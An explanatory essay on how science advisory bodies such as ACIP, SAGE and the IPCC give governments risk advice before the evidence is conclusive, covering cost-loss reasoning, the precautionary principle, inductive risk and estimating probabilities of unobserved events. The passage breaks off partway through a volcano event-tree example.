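# How science advisory bodies should advise governments on risks before the evidence is conclusive

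## What is advice before the evidence is conclusive, and who gives it?

A science advisory body is a group of experts that a government asks to explain what the evidence shows and, in some cases, to recommend what to do. Governments have such bodies for vaccines, floods, nuclear accidents and climate change, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Ministers often have to make decisions, such as whether to buy a vaccine or evacuate a valley, while the evidence is incomplete and the experts cannot yet tell whether the danger will arrive. If the experts wait until they are sure, their advice may come too late to be useful.

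Suppose heavy rain is approaching a river town, and the river may overflow its wall next week. No hydrologist can yet tell the mayor whether it will, but one can already tell him several useful things.

An adviser can say that if the river rises above five metres, water will reach the ground floor of the hospital and cut the only road north. This is a conditional warning, a statement of what would follow if an unconfirmed danger proved real. She needs a map and the height of the ground to give this warning, but not a weather forecast.

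With a forecast and a record of how rain in the hills has affected the river's level in town, she can add that there is a 30 per cent chance of the river passing five metres by Sunday. A probabilistic warning gives the chance that an event will happen within a given time. The deadline matters as much as the probability, since almost any river will eventually flood.

She can also urge the mayor to prepare. He could reserve ambulances and hospital beds in the next town today, and move the patients only if a gauge upstream reaches four metres. This is a contingency plan, a set of actions that people prepare in advance and carry out only if a specified event occurs. The gauge reading is the trigger, the agreed observation that sets the plan in motion. Reserving beds costs money even if the river stays low, but far less than moving the patients would. The hydrologist's advice now goes beyond hydrology,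 because it depends on judgments that the hospital comes before the school and that the beds are worth the money.

Advisory bodies differ most over that last kind of advice. Some may tell a government what to do, while others may only describe the state of the evidence.

### Four kinds of advisory body

A standing committee already exists when a new question comes up. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the federal government on vaccines since 1964. It reports to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Under the CDC's *ACIP Charter*, the health secretary appoints up to 19 voting members. Together they must cover a balanced range of scientific, clinical and public health expertise, and they must include someone who knows the consumer's or the community's side of vaccination. Another 33 people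 represent outside organisations, from paediatricians to drug manufacturers, but cannot vote.

ACIP may recommend action, including who should get which vaccine, at what dose and at what age. Its members usually review the evidence, draft a recommendation and vote, and the CDC director then decides whether to adopt it (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, 2026). Many federal and state laws refer to the resulting recommendations, so the committee's vote can determine what insurers pay for.

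The official who picks the members can also dismiss them. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and appointed others. In March 2026 a federal judge concluded that Kennedy had not followed the law requiring such committees to be balanced. The judge blocked 13 of the new appointments and set aside the votes the new members had taken. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the committee had not met since. The government told the appeals court in October that the order had left ACIP without a quorum, and some of the appeals judges also had doubts about how the lower court had written it.

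The gap has practical effects. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) covers a conference where Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed questions that nobody was answering, including whether to recommend an additional early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. (The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes the *Reporter*, is one of the plaintiffs.) A standing committee should be especially useful during an outbreak, but this one could not convene.

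An emergency advisory group is assembled only when an emergency occurs or is expected. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials manage the most severe crises. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs it. Participants come from government, universities and industry, and they change from meeting to meeting depending on the expertise needed. SAGE dates from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Before that, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, ministers heard from specialist groups directly or through the chief scientific and medical advisers. The UK still has more than 70 standing committees and councils, which are the first place to look for participants when SAGE has to assemble quickly.

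SAGE has sometimes worked on events that had not happened. Its *About us* page lists an activation in August 2019 over the potential breach of Toddbrook reservoir, which resembles the case of the town and its wall. The chief scientific adviser can also call a "precautionary SAGE" when a risk is growing but COBR has not yet met. Scientists met in this way over Zika in 2016, Ebola in 2018, and bird flu in the United States in 2024.

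SAGE does not make decisions or set policy. Under the guidance, it can describe how an emergency might develop, how likely each course is and what effects it would have. It can also propose technical solutions with their costs and drawbacks, and it must report how far the experts agree and why they differ. So SAGE can present the cases for evacuating and for waiting, and leave ministers to choose. The government department responsible for each risk does most of the contingency planning beforehand, with its own scientific advisers.

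A national academy is a society of eminent scientists outside government that studies questions the government brings to it. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and it now works with sister academies for engineering and medicine. Congress or a federal agency usually commissions a study, but the academies choose the committee, whose members serve without pay. A committee that reaches consensus may recommend action. The academies also hold workshops, whose proceedings record what the speakers said and contain no recommendations from the academies.

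One such record, the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), includes a talk by Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey on magnetic storms. The sun occasionally throws out a burst of plasma, which reaches Earth a couple of days later, disturbs the planet's magnetic field and can drive damaging currents through power lines. In March 1989 one such storm brought down the whole Hydro-Québec power system. A 2008 academies workshop considered a much larger storm and put its possible cost to the United States at $1 trillion to $2 trillion. That is a conditional warning on a national scale, and it holds whenever the storm comes. Love said that the possibility of such a storm led to a White House working group to coordinate the federal agencies. Power companies also have something like a contingency plan. When the sun throws out plasma, grid operators often add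 generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity.

An intergovernmental panel answers to many governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate change assessments*, governments agree what each assessment will cover, elect its scientific leaders, nominate authors and approve the summary for policymakers, while more than a thousand volunteer scientists evaluate the evidence. The relevant bureau of elected scientists makes the final choice of authors, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The authors assess published literature and do no new research for the assessment.

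The IPCC can assess what would follow from a given amount of warming and what various policies would achieve, but it may not tell governments which policy to adopt. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of restraint. It traces the practice to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, which has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years while leaving safety standards to other bodies. The paper also points out that having governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line commits them to it, but slows the work and gives them a chance to soften what they dislike.

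The IPCC publishes its main reviews every five to seven years, and Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) described nearly three years of argument over when the next should appear. More than 30 countries wanted it before the UN climate talks of November 2028. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and others wanted more time, so that scientists from poorer countries could contribute. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without agreement. In December, governments settled the next year's budget but put off the timetable again, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported. Such a panel can give its findings a standing that no single country's advisers could, but it is too slow to advise on a danger that may be a year away.

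### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever gives the advice, a plain warning can turn out in one of four ways.

| | The river floods | The river stays low |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser warned | Correct warning | False alarm |
| The adviser did not warn | Missed event | Correct silence |

The two errors are the false alarm, a warning of an event that does not happen, and the missed event, which happens without a warning. They harm different people in different ways. After a false alarm, the town has lost some wages and sandbags, and perhaps some trust in the hydrologist, while a missed event may have killed people. The hydrologist can miss fewer events by warning on weaker signs, but unless her forecasts improve, she will also raise more false alarms. How strong the signs should be before she warns depends on how much harm each error does, and it is not obvious that the scientist should decide this.

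The table suits a flat prediction, such as "the river will flood", better than it suits the other things she might say. A dry week does not refute her statement that five metres of water would reach the hospital. In the table, a dry week after a 30 per cent warning is a false alarm, even though she expected a dry week seven times out of ten. Only a long run of such warnings could show whether her 30 per cent was reliable. If the mayor reserved beds and the gauge never reached four metres, he has paid only for the reservation. Much of the appeal of early advice is that an adviser can speak up without everything depending on one prediction.

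### When experts know the odds, and when they do not

A probabilistic warning needs a probability, which experts can't always give. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If the river rose above five metres in 20 of the last 100 years, the base rate is 20 per cent a year. Provided nobody has dammed the river or paved over the hills, any competent hydrologist will estimate about the same figure. The probability is then known for practical purposes, and hydrologists can adjust it up or down using next week's forecast.

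Magnetic storms show that a record can give a usable probability for smaller events but not for the largest ones. Statistical models imply a storm like that of 1989 about every 44 years. An event with an average interval of *T* years has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n* of occurring at least once in *n* years, if the years are independent, so the chance of another such storm within a decade is about 20 per cent. Love noted that the bigger storms of 1859 and 1921 look like 500-year events, though they came only 62 years apart. By the same formula, a true 500-year event would return within 62 years about 12 per cent of the time, which is unusual but far from proof that the models are wrong. Somebody who counted two storms in the 163 years from 1859 to 2022 would instead estimate one in about 80 years. That rate is probably too high, since the count begins with a storm. The chance of such a storm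 in the next decade is 2 per cent on the 500-year estimate and 12 per cent on the 80-year one. Both analysts agree on what a great storm is and roughly what it would do, but two recorded storms are too few to settle their disagreement about the probability.

Deep uncertainty is worse than this because experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. At the same workshop, Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria, who advises on risk at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pointed out that governments have elaborate models for many natural hazards but none for many of the threats from people who mean harm. An attacker can choose a method that appears in no record. The effects of AI on society are another example of deep uncertainty. Velasco and colleagues observe that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what impact it can have, which they see as one reason AI policy is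 so unstable. An adviser may still be able to give a conditional warning or urge a plan, even when any percentage she offered would be little more than a guess.

The bodies that advise on AI, including a UN scientific panel created in 2025, focus mostly on general-purpose models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. Much of the evidence about them comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a mock company network to attack and record whether it breaks in.

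## How much evidence is enough to warn, and who should decide?

A 30 per cent chance of flooding may justify moving patients out of a hospital but not closing a factory across the road, because protecting each building would cost a different amount and a flood would do each a different amount of harm. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule to weigh the cost of protection against the harm.

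### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs *C*, and that a flood would cause a loss *L* which protection would prevent entirely. If the mayor protects the town, he pays *C* whatever the river does. If he does nothing, he loses *L* with probability *p*, which comes to *pL* on average. Protection is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L*, called the cost-loss ratio, is the probability above which protection is worth its cost. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson conclude that if protection costs a tenth of the loss, a user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10 per cent. Acting at just over 10 per cent is a good decision each time, even though almost nine times out of ten nothing will happen.

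Protection often prevents only part of a loss. Suppose it costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of a loss *L* that has probability *p*. A mayor who buys it has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, compared with *pL* if he doesn't. Buying it is worthwhile only when *p* > *C*/(*eL*), so the threshold rises as protection becomes less effective. If sandbags cost 100 and would prevent all of a loss of 1,000, they are worth buying when the probability of a flood is above 10 per cent. If they would prevent half the loss, the threshold is 20 per cent. If they would prevent only a tenth, they would save no more than they cost even if the flood were certain. An adviser who doesn't know how well the protection works therefore can't say whether the evidence is strong enough, even with a good understanding of the danger.

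The rule also relies on averages, but a town that a single flood could ruin has reason to care about more than its average cost. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will hold a skater. For a person of moderate means, betting one dollar on the ice at even odds is a good bet, but betting a thousand at the same odds is not. *L* should therefore measure how much harm the loss would do, which for a ruinous loss is more than its price. This makes *L* larger and the threshold lower.

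People in the same town have different cost-loss ratios, so no single probability is the right threshold for all of them to act on. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research notes that a forecasting system is most valuable to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the event. People with a far lower ratio would always protect themselves anyway, and people with a far higher one would seldom do so, so the forecast rarely changes what either group does.

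### Preparing first and protecting later

The mayor also has a third choice, which is to prepare. Suppose the probability of a flood is 5 per cent, the loss would be 1,000 and full protection costs 100. The probability is below the cost-loss ratio of 10 per cent, so protecting now is not worth the cost. But for 10 he can prepare, which allows him to protect the town later, for a further 100, if a reliable sign of the flood appears. Without preparation, he would have no time to respond to the sign.

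| | Cost if the flood comes | Cost if it does not | Average cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Protect now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare, and the sign appears in time | 110 | 10 | 15 |
| Prepare, but the sign never appears in time | 1,010 | 10 | 60 |

If the sign always comes before the flood, the mayor spends 10 on preparation every time and 100 on protection one time in twenty. His average cost is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15, less than a third of the cost of doing nothing.

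Signs sometimes come too late. Suppose that the sign appears in time in a share *s* of the cases where a flood is on its way. In those cases the mayor pays 100 for protection, and in the rest he loses 1,000. His average cost is

10 + 0.05 × [100*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*)] = 60 − 45*s*.

This is less than 50 when *s* is greater than 10/45, or about 22 per cent. Preparation is therefore worth its cost even if the gauge gives no timely warning in three floods out of four. The result depends on the low cost of preparation. If it cost 40 instead of 10, the warning would have to come in time in more than about 89 per cent of floods.

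The calculation assumes that the gauge never reaches its mark unless a flood is coming. Suppose instead that it gives a false sign, reaching its mark in a share *f* of the cases where no flood follows. The mayor then protects the town unnecessarily, which adds 0.95 × 100 × *f*, or 95*f*, to his average cost. If the sign precedes 80 per cent of floods and also appears in 10 per cent of the other cases, his average cost is 60 − 36 + 9.5 = 33.5. Preparing is still better than doing nothing, but its advantage is about half what it would be with a perfect sign. It becomes the worse choice once false signs appear in more than about 27 per cent of the cases without a flood.

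The same figures can be sorted into hits, misses and false alarms, which CAWCR uses to compute the cost of a forecasting system. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 end in a flood. The gauge catches 40 of those floods, misses 10, and gives 95 false alarms. The mayor therefore puts up protection 135 times, and in 95 of those cases, or 70 per cent, the river stays low. He is right to respond to every sign, because a 30 per cent chance of a flood is well above his threshold of 10 per cent. The residents may disagree after the fifth evacuation without a flood, and if they stop responding, the protection becomes less effective.

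### The value of waiting to learn

Preparation is valuable because it lets the mayor decide later, when he knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked out what such a delay is worth when one of the choices cannot be undone. Economists call this value quasi-option value, or often just option value.

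The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that somebody wants to turn into farmland. The crops have a known value. The forest may contain valuable genetic information or nothing much, and nobody will know which until later. If the owner waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it gives a total of 320. If it turns out to be poor, clearing it then gives 140, while keeping it gives only 60. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth (320 + 60)/2 = 190 on average, so clearing it today looks better when those are the only two options. But an owner who waits can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230 on average. That is 30 more than clearing it today, and this difference is the quasi-option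 value.

When the decision is whether to cut down a forest, waiting is the cautious course, because the trees stay up in the meantime. With many other dangers, harm builds up while everybody waits. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite implications for when to act. If a pollutant stays in the air for a century, a government can later relax a limit that proves too strict, but it cannot remove the pollution that a loose limit allowed. The possibility of bad news is therefore a reason for a stricter limit today. If instead the pollutant clears quickly but the filters that remove it last for decades, good news would leave companies with expensive equipment they don't need, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck adds that neither kind matters without uncertainty, because somebody who already knew all the costs and benefits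 would never regret the choice.

Which effect is stronger depends on the case, and it is not always the one that favors caution. Sims observes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that economic irreversibility, which comes from sunk costs and policies that are politically hard to reverse, is often larger than environmental irreversibility.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science should make a society act sooner. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed over time. The prospect of research is a reason to wait, since a society that knows more can match its effort to the danger. But waiting also means carrying more risk into the future, which is a reason to act now. The reason to act now outweighs the reason to wait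 only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk, where prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. For the utility functions that economists use most often, a single number γ determines both. At consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only when γ is below one. Many economic models assume a γ above one, and in those the prospect of better science is a reason to do less now.

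In a later chapter, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich concluded that the familiar advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", since other effects can outweigh it. The prospect of knowing more soon therefore does not by itself favour either acting or waiting. An adviser can more usefully tell a minister which mistake would be harder to undo, acting needlessly or waiting too long, and whether new evidence will come in time to be used. If no new evidence is coming, as the OECD chapter points out, there is nothing to gain by delay.

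### The precautionary principle

At the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where the damage could be serious or irreversible. This weak form of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for delay, but a government can still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or would not work. A French law of 1995, which Gollier and colleagues quote, similarly requires only measures with an acceptable cost. Anyone who uses the cost-loss rule already accepts the weak form, since the rule does not require *p* to be near 100 per cent.

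The strong form of the precautionary principle requires action. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and declared that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. In the most demanding versions, nobody may proceed until they have shown that the activity is safe. Whether any version binds states, and which one, is a legal question. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle obliges states to regulate AI, but they acknowledge that its exact legal contours are still in dispute.

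Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A regulator who holds back a new medicine until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects, but some of them die of the disease in the meantime. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In the river town, frail patients could drown if they stay in the hospital and could die in the ambulance if they leave, and nobody can prove either choice safe. Sunstein thinks the principle appeals to people because they notice some risks and overlook others, so it seems to favor one option. He accepts the weak form, which he considers close to a truism, and a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

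In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied by restricting the strong form to cases where it makes sense. He would have decision-makers choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin, only when four conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options have outcomes they could not accept, and all the outcomes under consideration are realistic. Reserving hospital beds could meet these conditions, since the money matters little compared with the patients' lives. Moving the patients meets them only if the journey is safe. If both options could kill people, Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, so it avoids Sunstein's contradiction but doesn't help with some of the hardest decisions.

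Daniel Steel, another philosopher, tried to keep the principle useful in more cases. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) he argued that a precaution must be proportional, which means passing two tests. The first, consistency, requires that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Suppose the town acts on any scientifically plausible threat to many lives. If moving the patients would itself plausibly kill many people, that standard cannot justify moving them. Reserving ambulances passes easily. The second test, efficiency, requires the town to choose the cheapest effective precaution among those that pass the first. Steel thus answers Sunstein that a side effect blocks a precaution only if the evidence for the side effect is as good as the evidence for the danger, so a vague worry about reserving ambulances would not be enough.

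Steel's version seems to me the more useful of the two for an adviser, because it focuses attention on which precaution to choose. Someone must still decide how plausible a threat must be, which means setting the same kind of threshold as *C*/*L* but without numbers.

Another argument for precaution is that later decision-makers may lack restraint. The economists Martimort and Guillouet modelled a society that will trigger lasting damage if its activity passes a tipping point at an unknown level. They found that if society is unlikely to reach the tipping point early, a precautionary limit imposed at the start can be the best policy, because later decision-makers would otherwise expand the activity too quickly.

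### When nobody can state the probability

The rules differ a good deal in the guidance they provide when the probability estimate is poor or missing. How experts can estimate a probability without a long record is a separate problem.

To use the cost-loss rule, the mayor does not have to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below his threshold. Suppose protection is worth its cost when the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. If the experts disagree over whether the chance is 1 per cent or 6 per cent, he can decide against protection without waiting for them to agree. Their disagreement would affect his decision only if some estimates were above 10 per cent and others below.

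Preparation makes this easier still. With a perfectly reliable sign, preparing costs 10 + 100*p* on average. That is cheaper than doing nothing if *p* is above about 1.1 per cent, and cheaper than protecting now if *p* is below 90 per cent. Experts who disagree widely about *p* could still agree that it lies in that range. If the sign appears in time before only half of all floods, the range shrinks to between 2.2 and 16.4 per cent. A mayor who cannot get a better estimate of *p* may therefore benefit from paying for a better gauge.

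Maximin requires no probabilities. Jeffrey discusses a close relative, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, under which people make their largest possible risk as small as they can. He calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". In the example, protecting now costs at most 100, while preparing can cost 110 even with a perfect sign. Somebody who looks only at the worst results therefore protects now, even if the chance of a flood is one in a million. Gardiner's second condition is meant to prevent this, since a mayor who minds spending 100 every year does not meet it.

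Steel replaces the probability with a standard of evidence, such as a plausible mechanism for the harm. The weak form of the precautionary principle requires only that the mayor not treat his ignorance as a reason for doing nothing. According to the OECD chapter, the reasoning about option value can still apply if waiting would reveal something about the probabilities. A government in that position might pay for research and preparation together, since research would be of little use if its results came too late for anyone to respond.

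### Who sets the threshold?

Before the mayor can fill in *C* and *L*, he has to judge how much a life is worth relative to a day's wages, which river measurements can't settle. This suggests that the scientist should supply *p* and the elected official should supply *C* and *L*, but philosophers have argued for seventy years over whether scientists can estimate *p* without making value judgments themselves.

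Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner compared testing whether a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of factory-made belt buckles is free of defects. Anybody would demand far more evidence about the drug. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

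Researchers make this choice when they set a significance level. If there is no real effect, a test at the 5 per cent level will still report an effect about one time in twenty. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but, with the same data, misses more real effects. Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels. Philosophers now call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

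Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. It might be probable enough for someone who wants to inoculate monkeys but not nearly probable enough for someone who wants to inoculate children. The scientist in the laboratory may not know how the vaccine will be used, and a general scientific law will affect many decisions with different stakes. So there is no single answer to how bad it would be to accept a hypothesis wrongly. On Jeffrey's view, scientists should assign a probability, and those who use the vaccine can apply their own thresholds. The hydrologist who tells the mayor there is a 30 per cent chance, and says no more, is following his advice.

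Rudner anticipated this move. He argued that reporting a probability of 30 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 30 per cent, so the same problem returns. That seems too quick, because somebody can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But a public adviser must also communicate her results in some particular form. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument and rebuilds it around this requirement. Suppose that a committee reports risks as low, medium or high, and the hydrologist's own view falls between medium and high. She has to round it one way or the other, and it would be strange if she didn't consider which error would be worse.

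Heather Douglas objected to Jeffrey's reply on different grounds. She argued that even scientists who only report probabilities make many decisions in reaching them. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to show that scientists risk error when they choose a method, characterise their data and interpret the results. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats fed dioxin counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks exposing people to a poison. An official who later receives a probability of cancer cannot adjust it for choices he doesn't know about.

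In her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. The hydrologist may ask for less proof of a danger to a hospital than of a danger to a car park, but her wish for the mayor to build a better wall would not justify raising her estimate.

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, defended the older division of labour in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can avoid risky choices by hedging their statements until no reasonable person would doubt them. They can give a range instead of a number, state the assumptions a result depends on, or report only that something is possible. If a doubtful batch of slides could change the answer, they can report both answers. In his view, a sufficiently careful statement is as secure as the everyday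 facts everyone relies on, so scientists can accept it without making a special judgment about how harmful an error would be.

The conditional warning illustrates Betz's point. The hydrologist who tells the mayor that five metres of water would reach the hospital does not have to decide how likely such a flood is or how much evidence would be enough. Her choice to mention the hospital reflects a judgment about what matters, but most defenders of value-free science accept that values influence which questions scientists ask.

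Hedging makes advice less useful, though. If the hydrologist widens her range to 2 to 60 per cent, nobody can fault her, but the mayor learns very little. How far she widens it depends on how she weighs the risk of being wrong against the risk of being useless. Betz can answer that if the science supports nothing narrower, she should say so. But usually the science supports several statements of different precision, with different degrees of confidence, and she has to choose one for the first line of her report. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, make a similar point about risk assessment in general, that some trade-offs in research are unavoidable and no formal method settles them.

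I think Douglas is right that values get into estimates, but that is no reason to let in more, and Jeffrey and Betz still give advisers the better working habit. A committee that reports a probability, a range and the two or three choices that most affected the estimate leaves most of the decision to the official. This is close to what Rudner himself wanted. He thought objectivity in science lay partly in being precise about which value judgments had gone into an inquiry, since a scientist who ignores them still makes them, but carelessly.

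Advisers cannot easily hand over the decision about whether to speak at all. A hydrologist who sees a 3 per cent chance of a flood at midnight cannot leave it to the mayor to decide whether the risk justifies waking him, because she would have to wake him to ask. The UK's chief scientific adviser faces a similar choice when considering whether to call a precautionary meeting of SAGE, and both advisers are applying a threshold, whether or not anyone has written it down.

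### Roles for the adviser

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles a scientist can take towards a decision. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to find a use for them. A science arbiter answers the factual questions a decision-maker asks. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out or widens the range of possible actions and leaves the choice to somebody else.

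In the river town, the pure scientist publishes a paper on rainfall in the hills. When the mayor asks, the arbiter tells him there is a 30 per cent chance that the river will reach five metres by Sunday. The advocate tells him to evacuate. The honest broker presents evacuation, sandbags, reserved beds and doing nothing as options, with the cost of each and what it would save at different river levels. Only the broker is likely to mention a cheap preparation that the mayor had not asked about, unless the advocate happens to favour it.

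Pielke thinks an adviser's right role depends on the situation. When people share aims and the science is fairly certain, facts may be enough. His example is a group in the path of a tornado, who all want to survive and mainly need to know where it is going. If people disagree about aims or the science is uncertain, he thinks advisers have to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. Warnings before the evidence is conclusive nearly always require this choice, because the science is uncertain even when everyone shares the same aim. An adviser who only answers questions will often be too passive for this work.

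Real advisory bodies combine the roles. SAGE and the IPCC are both partly arbiters and partly brokers. ACIP comes closest to the advocate because it recommends one course of action, although the government created it to do that. Brokering is hard for one person, who rarely knows enough about hospitals, roads and rivers to describe all the options fairly. Pielke expects a committee with varied expertise to do it better.

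The practice he warns against most is stealth advocacy, which means arguing for a policy while appearing only to report the science. A hydrologist who wants an evacuation, and fears that a 20 per cent chance of flooding will not persuade the mayor, may be tempted to choose the model that gives 40 per cent. Doing so may even save lives once, but the mayor's decision will then depend partly on her threshold for evacuating, and he cannot separate it from his own. The mayor can reduce the temptation by setting the threshold before the rain starts and telling her to call him at any hour once the chance passes 10 per cent. Voters can then hold him responsible for the threshold if it leads to a false alarm.

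## How can experts estimate the probability of something that has not happened?

The hydrologist in the river town could count a century of floods. Suppose the mayor asks her instead about the dam upstream, which has stood for a hundred years without failing. She has no failures to count, but the dam's record is still evidence that its yearly risk is not high, because a dam with a high chance of failing each year would probably have failed by now.

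### What a clean record can show

Let *p* be the chance that an event happens in one trial, where a trial might be a year, an operation or a patient taking a drug. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

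The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the upper 95 per cent bound on *p*. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies this bound to side effects. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 people suffers a particular side effect, it may still affect up to 0.3 per cent of later patients.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No report included an injury to a major blood vessel that cost the patient a limb or a life. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some surgeons had treated few patients.

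The bound is a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious may lead to worse decisions. For the dam, the bound is 3 per cent a year. If strengthening the dam is worth the cost only when the yearly chance of failure is above 2 per cent, a mayor who uses the bound will pay for the work. But someone who began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, and then learned of the hundred clean years, would put next year's chance at 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent, which is too low to justify the work. If records of similar dams showed one failure in 10,000 years of operation, a sensible engineer's estimate would be far lower still. Winkler and his co-authors recommend using all such information and being "candid" rather than conservative.

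The formula also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones and that the trials are independent. A drug trial in healthy adults reveals little about frail patients of 85. Daily readings of a river gauge are not independent, since one wet week produces seven similar readings. According to *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006), the Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, had been quiet for 400 years when it began to erupt in July 1995. For a volcano with that record, the rule of 3/*n* gives an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on the annual probability of an eruption. That figure was no guide to the following months once steam was exploding from the mountain.

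### Event trees

When a volcano becomes restless, scientists can often estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster more easily than that of the disaster itself. An event tree sets out those steps as branches and gives each one a conditional probability, meaning its chance if the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end.

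Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, work through an example in which an imaginary volcano has begun to shake and a town lies 10 kilometres to its north. The main danger is a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that almost nobody in its path survives.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Rising magma is causing the unrest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
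| The magma erupts | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The eruption is moderately large | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.9 | 0.034 |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| It travels at least 10 km | 0.2 | 0.002 |

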